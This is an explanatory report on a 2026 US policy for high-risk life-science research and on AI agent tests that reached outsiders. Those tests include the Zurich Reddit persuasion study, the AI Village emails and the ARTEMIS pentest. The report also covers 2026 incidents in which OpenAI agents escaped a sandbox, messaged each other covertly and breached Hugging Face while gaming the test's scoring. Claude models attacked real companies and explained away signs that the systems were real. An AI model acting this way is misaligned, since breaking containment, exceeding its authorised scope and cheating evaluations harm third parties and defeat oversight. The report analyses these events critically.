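- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

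The ban on making agents more harmful also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. According to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, scientists have warned that existing organisms would have no immune defences against them. The last outcome would cover rebuilding the 1918 flu virus, which scientists have already done.

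Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". These include serious damage to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples are an outbreak that hospitalizes so many people that the health system stops working properly, and the loss of trade in an important farm product. Dangerous information can also cause the harm, even if the agent never escapes.

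Without the second condition, the ban would cover nearly all of microbiology. Researchers often change which cells a harmless virus can infect, for instance, and that alone would not make their work dangerous under the policy. Applying the condition requires someone to judge how bad the consequences could be.

This replaces the approach of the 2014 pause, which named particular agents, and of P3CO, which covered only likely pandemic pathogens. A list of agents is easy to check but can miss new threats. The new definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals or plants, spoil food or damage equipment. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies, describes the change as a move to a risk-based approach centred on possible consequences.

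Under the wider definition, the mpox plan and EcoHealth's bat virus experiments would probably have gone to reviewers, even without proof that the bat viruses could infect people. The definition also reopens the old argument about mice, because adapting a virus to make mice ill changes the species it can infect, even if the purpose is to test a vaccine. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. According to a footnote, readers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm, but it does not specify how much the benefit should count.

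#### The category that needs review

Agencies may still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research after a special review. This research could lead to one of the seven outcomes and have similarly serious consequences. It counts only if relevant experts expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The two categories therefore differ largely in whether the research carries a non-trivial likelihood or a substantial risk, and the policy defines only the first term. P3CO's "reasonably anticipated" was similarly vague, but the stakes are higher now because the distinction determines whether research gets a review or gets no federal money.

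The review also has a narrower purpose than before. P3CO's reviewers could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified the risks. The new reviewers must make sure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers must submit a risk mitigation plan that changes the experiment to ensure this, and better locks or protective suits alone would not be enough.

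### Research abroad

The policy's other main category, international research of concern, is defined mainly by where research is done and who does it, rather than by how dangerous it is. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research by a listed institution or person elsewhere outside the United States. Because the definition of life sciences covers all of biology, even a harmless study of rice in a country of concern would be ineligible.

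The rule for other countries does depend on risk. If research could reasonably threaten public health or security and the country's oversight is inadequate, the funding agency must assess the threat and decide whether the institution can supervise the work. Assuming China was a listed country, these rules would have barred NIH from funding the Wuhan experiments through EcoHealth, regardless of the dispute over whether they were gain-of-function research.

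### Who could stop a proposal?

Suppose a researcher at an American university wants money from the Department of Agriculture to find out whether a cattle virus could evolve to evade the vaccine farmers use. The result might help vaccine makers, but an escaped virus could ruin farms and stop beef exports.

The researcher has to classify the study before applying for federal money. If she concludes that it is dangerous gain-of-function research, she cannot get the money. If she thinks it only has the potential to be such research, she must analyse the risks and benefits with a review group at her university. The group needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. She signs a statement of her conclusion, and a designated university official certifies that the application is accurate. The university can stop the application by refusing to certify or submit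 it.

The department then checks the researcher's classification as well as the science. It can turn her down, or decide the study belongs in a more dangerous category than she thought. If it is interested, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. It sends both to the independent third-party review body, a single board for the whole government. The board should give its advice within 90 days if practicable. It might recommend a safer version of the study, such as one that examines only samples from sick cattle.

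The department makes the final decision. In one place, the policy allows funding "following review and recommendation" by the board, which could mean that the board has to recommend the project. Elsewhere, the board's advice only informs the agency's decision. The department must not fund research that is dangerous under the policy, but the policy does not specify what happens if the board considers a study dangerous and the department disagrees. The board therefore seems to be advisory, although an agency that ignored it would take a considerable political risk.

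If the study goes ahead, the university group checks it at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the university and the department within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline is clearer than the requirement for "immediate" notification in EcoHealth's grant.

Nobody has to consult the farmers whose cattle could catch the virus. The government encourages but does not require universities to put local people on their review groups. Farmers might first learn of the study from the board's annual public report, and the board can leave out sensitive details.

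#### How independent is the board?

The federal funding agencies set up the board, and government officials may sit on it alongside outside experts. "Independent" therefore mainly means that the agency considering a grant does not do the review alone. Specialists interviewed in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) raised doubts about who would choose the reviewers.

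This arrangement is still stronger than P3CO's anonymous committee, which depended on referrals. The new board must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements declaring that their work raises no concern. If program officers or scientists fail to flag a project, as Ebright suspected in 2025, an audit could find it.

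### Exceptions and penalties

The policy allows expedited review but no waiver from the ban. Agency heads may request expedited review for work that is needed in a declared health or agricultural emergency, or is critical to national security, if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. They must first consult OSTP and the president's national security adviser, and the board should then finish its review within 30 days. Officials who wanted to bypass the process on national security grounds, as Nickels described, seem to have got a faster review instead.

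A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the university's. Grant terms must make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses if someone knowingly makes a false claim for its money.

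Researchers can face penalties for lying and also for failing to "recognize and report" dangerous work that nobody had anticipated. This could discourage ordinary studies. A biologist may honestly expect a safe result and get a dangerous one, and the policy does not specify how obvious the danger must be before missing it becomes an offence.

### AI and computer-only biology

Scientists may use federal money to design new biological agents on a computer, as long as no entity of concern is involved. The ordinary rules apply if a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

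A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a virus in a freezer. But someone else could use the design to build the virus, and the policy counts dangerous information as a possible harm. The next safeguard would be screening by the companies that make DNA to order. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called on lawmakers to make those companies screen orders and keep records. OSTP had missed an August 2025 deadline for its own policy on synthetic genetic material.

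Researchers also use general-purpose AI models to plan laboratory work. According to the Pandora Report, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people who disguised their locations had tried to use its Claude models to plan experiments that would help bird flu adapt to mammals. Some security experts were alarmed, but the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work resembled ordinary virology with mutations already found in nature. If specialists disagree about the same plans, reviewers applying the US definition will probably disagree too.

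### How scientists and critics reacted

The government presented the policy as stricter and simpler. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the HHS office for emergency preparedness (ASPR) promised "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective policies.

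Many scientists found the policy unclear. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, supported strong oversight but called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. It warned that broad definitions and high penalties would stop work needed for future outbreaks. Speaking to CIDRAP News for *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards, but said the United States should spend money on safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

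Marc Lipsitch, who has moved from Harvard to Stanford since he criticised the 2017 framework, cautiously supported the 2025 order. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he says the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. The government denies this, but researchers who are unsure what the policy forbids and face a five-year penalty may avoid the subject anyway. For now, Lipsitch's uncertainty is a better guide than Gronvall's view, because the same wording could lead to a few refusals a year or several hundred.

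Some critics of the research had feared a much weaker policy. Ebright warned in 2025 that the government might restrict work only in China and other countries of concern, which he said would be "a tragic error". The final policy also covers American laboratories and includes the enforcement measures he had wanted. In a commentary published by biosafetynow, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed the most dangerous experiments, said the 2024 policy had failed to deal with them and called it "nonsense" to complain that the 2025 order had left a policy vacuum.

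Others want to take the final decision away from the funders. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, Redfield and Moffit (2026) argue that an independent commission should approve risky grants instead of NIH. The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bipartisan Senate bill, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025. The president's policy leaves the final decision with the funders, and agencies could reverse the policy without a vote in Congress.

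### From announcement to practice

The 2025 suspensions remain in place after the policy's release until agencies have published their own guidance and set up the review mechanisms, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026. Some, such as the antibody studies, may never have needed special review, but their researchers have no board to ask until the new system is running.

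Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to create the board and until 17 November to issue guidance. The policy also sets a later deadline for the guidance, 180 days after approval, which falls in January 2027. Universities have the same 180 days to set up their review groups, although they need the guidance to know what the groups should do. It is unclear whether the agencies met either autumn deadline.

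By September, without waiting for the government, two specialists, David Gillum of Arizona State University and Rebecca Moritz, had drafted a white paper on what the guidance should contain. They were asking scientists and safety officers where the policy needed clearer explanations and examples. The request suggests that two months after the policy's release, people in charge of compliance still had basic questions about it.

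### Work without federal money

The funding ban does not make dangerous gain-of-function research illegal. A university that receives federal life sciences money must look for such work on its campus, even when someone else pays, and report it to its main funding agency every year. Boston University would have had to assess its hybrid COVID-19 virus against the new definition and report it if it qualified. But the university could have paid for the experiment itself. The government only strongly encourages universities to stop dangerous work it does not fund, and an annual report could arrive after the experiment is over.

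A company with no federal funding has no duty to report. The government encourages it to follow similar procedures and warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of getting federal grants or contracts later, but this warning matters little to companies that don't want federal money. A company that uses an agent on the federal select agent list must still register and follow the select agent rules. Otherwise, federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

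The policy acknowledges this in its first footnote, which says that stopping all such research in the United States would need a new statute. It leaves other ways of controlling private work to a group of agencies. Until Congress acts, a private laboratory can lawfully run experiments that the government says nobody should do "in any circumstance".

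## Who gives permission when AI agents are deliberately tested among real people?

AI testers have no equivalent of the new US board for pathogen research. Permission to test an AI agent among real people depends on who runs the test and whose systems the agent will use. Three well-documented tests from 2024 and 2025 were designed to involve contact with outsiders, unlike the security tests that reached outsiders unintentionally in 2026. A university ethics committee advised on the first, the non-profit that ran the second set its rules, and the owner of a computer network agreed to the third.

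### The Reddit experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Researchers linked to the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how persuasive AI can be. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written replies from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

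The researchers withheld their names from their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the AI models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the team used a model trained on replies that had won deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament.

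The team replied to 1,061 posts but excluded more than half from the analysis because they were later deleted. Among the remaining 478, personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The gap between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error, so profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, brought no clear benefit.

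The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the number of comments at 1,783, but the archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release contains 1,532. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history, in 43% of the archived comments. It posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so one of them presumably approved these comments too.

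#### What the ethics committee could do

In April 2024, the university's ethics committee for arts and social sciences saw the plan for the study, which was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging", according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow all the platform's rules. The researchers told nobody on the forum until they had finished, although its rules ban undisclosed AI. The committee could not stop them because its advice was not legally binding, yet they wrote in their draft that the committee had "approved" the study.

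The committee may also have reviewed a different experiment from the one that took place. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) say the committee authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. In one prompt, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

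It was not even clear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. The university still gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

#### How the users' complaint ended

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise, examine how the study had passed review, and advise against publication. They argued that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments on online communities.

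The ethics committee replied that it had no power to prevent publication. The university also defended publishing, saying that the study had produced important insights and that the risks to users were minimal. The moderators then told the forum's users about the study on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company was sending "formal legal demands" to the university and the researchers.

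By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish. They also apologised and permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported. The university said the decision was the researchers' own, but the timing suggests that bad publicity and Reddit's lawyers persuaded them after the ethics complaint had failed to. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The outcomes of the university's own investigation and of Reddit's demands are unclear.

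### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running public experiment by Sage, an American non-profit. In April 2025 Sage gave four AI agents a computer each, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. It has since added newer models and changed the goal many times. Anyone can watch the agents on the project's website. Each agent has a Google account and can send email, because Sage wants to see how well the agents handle real tasks such as running a shop or organising an event.

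The agents began contacting strangers well before the incident that made the project notorious. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Sage's own account from November 2025, reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably reached nobody.

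On Christmas Day, Sage told the agents to "do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 began writing to famous programmers to thank them for their work. It found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the public record of a change to Go's code, and emailed him six paragraphs of praise. Unlike the Reddit comments, the email was openly from an AI. Pike was furious and said so in public. According to an AI Village summary quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, also complained, and the agents had understood the goal as sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers".

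The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025). He objects less to the agents' mistakes than to Sage letting them email strangers without a person checking the messages first. Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but admitted that Sage should probably have made the change when the agents first started writing to organisations.

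The new rule is an instruction, so an agent can still break it. Willison at first thought Sage should switch off the email accounts instead, but then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open a new account elsewhere, so it would need the instruction anyway.

The rule also left the agents other ways to reach outsiders. About three months later, Sage set them a new goal, described in AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* The agents held live conversations with more than 15 outside agents. After they failed to submit a comment on government policy themselves, an outside agent helped them get it submitted.

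### ARTEMIS

Companies often hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on the live computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. They compared ten professionals, each paid $2,000, with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a new system in which a supervising agent assigns tasks to other agents.

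The university agreed to the test and its limits. Testers could attack only the machines on 12 listed parts of the network. The university's existing policy on reporting security flaws protected them legally and forbade seriously disruptive or destructive actions. The researchers also ruled out phishing, locking people out of their accounts, and touching outside suppliers' systems.

A member of the research team watched each agent in real time while the university's IT staff watched the network. The team could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. No agent left the agreed area, and the university fixed all the weaknesses before the researchers published.

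The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 weaknesses it reported were real, and it cost $59 an hour to run. A cheaper version, at $18 an hour, came seventh, and only about half of its reports were correct. Two of the existing agents refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and never refused, so testers cannot count on a model's refusals to keep an experiment within bounds.

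Close cooperation with the IT staff made the test less realistic. They knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The results therefore show that ARTEMIS can find weaknesses in a real network, but not that it could do so while defenders were trying to stop it.

### Two tests from 2026

The App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues involved Apple, which had not set up the test. Their agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit a simple breathing-exercise app, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one, and they discovered this only when they read the logs.

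The researchers tried to limit the burden on Apple. They stopped both rehearsals before submission to avoid adding to its review queue, and a person had to approve the app's public release. But they told Apple's security team about the experiment only once they had results. The direct burden on Apple was the time it took to review one working but slightly faulty app, though thousands of such tests would burden it far more.

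People who might meet an agent can also choose to take part. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a month-long residential gathering in California in June 2026, where the organisers offered residents personal AI agents. Residents had to activate the agents themselves. Asking people first is much easier when they all live in one place and the organisers already know who they are.

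### Why ethics boards often miss these tests

Research-ethics boards protect human subjects, the people whom researchers study. In the United States, the main federal rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Under these rules, someone generally counts as a subject only if the researchers obtain information about that person. In most agent tests, the researchers are studying the software. Pike received an unwanted email, but Sage wanted to know what the agent would do, not how Pike would react, so an ethics board might reasonably have decided that he was not a research subject.

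The Zurich committee reviewed the Reddit plan because that experiment measured people's opinions. An ethics board also approved the ARTEMIS study, but the protections Lin and colleagues describe under that approval, such as consent to screen recording and secure data storage, applied to the ten human testers. Everyone else on the network relied on the IT department and the university's security policy for protection.

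A 2021 study found that only 13.9% of the Reddit research it examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board", according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* Much of that research involves only reading public posts, which is less intrusive than having an agent reply to them. Jaidka and Ahmed did not need ethics approval to analyse the Zurich comments, because an AI had written them and they contained no personal information. That seems right for their study, but requiring approval only for research on human data can leave out the people an agent bothers or deceives.

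A company that tests an agent with its own money usually falls outside the Common Rule, so it needs an ethics board's approval only if a partner, a funder or another law requires it. Companies experimented on people without their knowledge long before AI agents existed. In 2014 Facebook was criticized for altering thousands of users' news feeds to see how their friends' posts affected their moods, and it later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way. Other laws still apply to such tests. Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned that the profiling of Reddit users might have broken privacy law, though she had not opened a formal investigation.

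### Whose consent is enough?

The owner's consent worked well for ARTEMIS because the university controlled everything the agents were allowed to access, understood the risks and could stop the test. But the students and staff who used the network had not agreed individually, and the human testers found a flaw that exposed users' login details. The university could reasonably decide for them because it was already responsible for their security and they benefited from the repairs. It could not have consented for its suppliers, whose systems were off limits.

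An online forum also has people in charge, its moderators, though they don't own it. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, compares them to school administrators, whom researchers would ask before studying the pupils. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she says the Zurich team needed the moderators' permission, which the moderators say they would have refused.

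Even with the moderators' permission, the researchers would still have had duties to individual users. Hurst would let researchers skip advance consent only if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They would also have to explain what they did to participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the Reddit study was no longer low-risk, but admits she might not have foreseen this had she been on the committee.

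Nobody could have consented on behalf of everyone the AI Village agents might email. An agent with an open-ended goal chooses its contacts as it works, so its testers do not know in advance whose consent to seek. If a person checked each message before it was sent, as Willison wanted, someone would at least have decided that it was worth a stranger's time, though the recipient still would not have consented.

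Sage's rule applies only to Sage's agents. In September 2026, a self-described autonomous Claude agent emailed the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who published the message in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The agent said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It listed three rules about honesty and identity, none of which forbade writing to strangers. It is unclear who was running the agent or whether this was an experiment.

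### Is realism a good enough reason?

The researchers who ran these tests all argue that artificial settings don't show what they want to study. The Zurich team pointed out that earlier persuasion studies mostly used paid volunteers who knew researchers were observing them. Binksmith said Sage could not learn how agents perform real tasks without letting them interact with the real world. Lin and colleagues say standard hacking exercises lack the size, clutter and unpredictability of a working network.

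These are good reasons for using real systems, but not all of them justify hiding the test from the people involved. The university's IT staff knew about ARTEMIS, and the AI Village emails disclosed that an AI had written them. Only the Zurich researchers had a scientific reason for secrecy, because they were measuring how people responded, and people might have responded differently if they knew they were dealing with a machine.

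The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. That method is much safer, but it cannot show whether a real person would change their mind mid-argument. The Zurich experiment could show this, but losing more than half of its posts made its results less reliable. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research-ethics commission, called its scientific quality "more than dubious" and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics".

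As a compromise, researchers who study misinformation sometimes tell people they are in a study but disguise its exact purpose until the end. The Zurich team could have looked for a forum with willing moderators and asked its members to join a study of online debate, without saying which replies came from an AI. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary users, but the researchers could probably have published what they found.

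## What happened when AI security tests reached outsiders in 2026?

The ARTEMIS agents attacked only a network whose owner had agreed to the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AISI disclosed that agents in their security tests had targeted people and companies that had not agreed to take part.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* to treating the incidents as a single story, as many people had, because they involved different failures. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had left its test environment connected to the internet by mistake. AISI had connected its agents on purpose but had not told them what they could use the connection for.

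### OpenAI: the agents broke out

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software to retrieve a hidden answer. The company ran the test on its own research systems and intended the agents to have no internet access. They could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and OpenAI relied on that service to keep them from reaching anything else. OpenAI acknowledged in its first public statement that it had also left its usual safeguards off. An internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with its normal safeguards, also took part.

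Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and some tried increasingly risky ways around them. In written reasoning that OpenAI has quoted, one agent acknowledged that its instructions were to attack an assigned target, not an outside company.

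#### The warnings

The first warning came in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team saw an agent using the package service to exchange messages with other agents. The team also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run where agents were also exchanging messages through the package service. But the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

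The agents kept using the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The next day staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

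The restart is harder to defend than the decision of 27 June, because OpenAI knew by then that its agents had taken over part of its own systems. The leaders handling the incident seem to have treated it as a fixable software flaw. They either did not know about the agents' messages or did not understand their importance, although one team had seen the messages in May and the on-call staff had in June. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone outside the company had a say in the restart.

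#### The break-in

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used a customer's account on another service, which OpenAI has not named.

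METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that studied the logs, found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026), had described the agents as looking for the answers.

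Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and cut the agents off on 13 July, according to a summary of its timeline by the blogger Dubach. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers instead, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI had switched off such filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

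On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its own research systems. By then its agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

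OpenAI admitted what had happened soon after it found out. But its agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alert of 19 July, and that alert concerned their activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. The company already had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the run.

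### Anthropic: tests that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its security tests that day after finding suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had identified three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident happened in April.

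Irregular had built the environments for all six runs. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could search for the hidden data, which would have mattered much less in a closed environment.

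The most serious incident spanned four of the six runs. Irregular had invented a company for Claude to attack, but the invented name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on. In a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic (2026) added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

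In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one that belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

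Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, then told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The organisations might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked, whereas Hugging Face would have known about its attack whatever OpenAI did.

#### A fourth case, and a retraction

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. This brought the total to seven runs and meant that six months had passed between the first known break-in and the decision to stop testing. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from other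 kinds of work, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It found that Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was online and tended to explain that evidence away. Some coverage of the September assessment still gave the July explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that the environment had lied by accident "and the model believed it".

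The change weakens the view that a misconfigured network was the only problem in the Irregular cases. Anthropic still believes that a closed network would have prevented all four incidents. But more accurate instructions might not have been enough, at least for Mythos 5. When Anthropic reran parts of that model's test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

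### The same contractor's other customers

On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI models had also attacked a real website because it shared a name with the fictional target. The models had received the same false assurance that they were offline. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the model appeared to have exploited a basic weakness, and that it then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but was still investigating.

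Meta disclosed a similar incident the next day, saying only that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) repeats a report in The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the victim's internal systems.

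Irregular waited for its customers to make their own statements before publishing *Addressing Recent Incidents* in mid-August. The test whose invented company name matched a real one was meant to show whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but it missed this one, which was not widely known. The instructions gave the models the addresses of the simulated target inside Irregular's network, and in the vast majority of runs the models attacked only that target.

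The company gives several reasons for not noticing the exceptions. Customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a test involves thousands of runs. The stray attacks often came hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary monitoring tools are of little use because a hacking test produces a lot of suspicious activity even when it goes as planned. These are good reasons for missing a stray attack in the logs, but they do not explain why nobody checked beforehand whether the machines were online. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

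Anthropic's first three incidents each used a different test scenario, so they don't all fit Irregular's description of the disclosures as one problem that came from a single scenario. That description does fit the attacks on the company with the matching name. The incidents shared one fault, the open connection, and the matching name only made one particular company a likely victim.

Irregular also argues, as AISI does, that tests sometimes need internet access to be realistic. That may be true, but it does not justify these tests, because everyone involved had meant them to run offline.

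#### Who was responsible?

The mistake was easy to miss because of how the developers and their contractor, Irregular, had divided the work. The developers supplied models without their usual filters and Irregular supplied the environment meant to contain them, so each side could assume that the other had checked the environment. Anthropic admits that either it or Irregular could have caught the problem by testing the connections before the runs or watching the logs during them, and says it is making repairs as though the responsibility were its own. Meta and OpenAI put more emphasis on Irregular's configuration in their statements.

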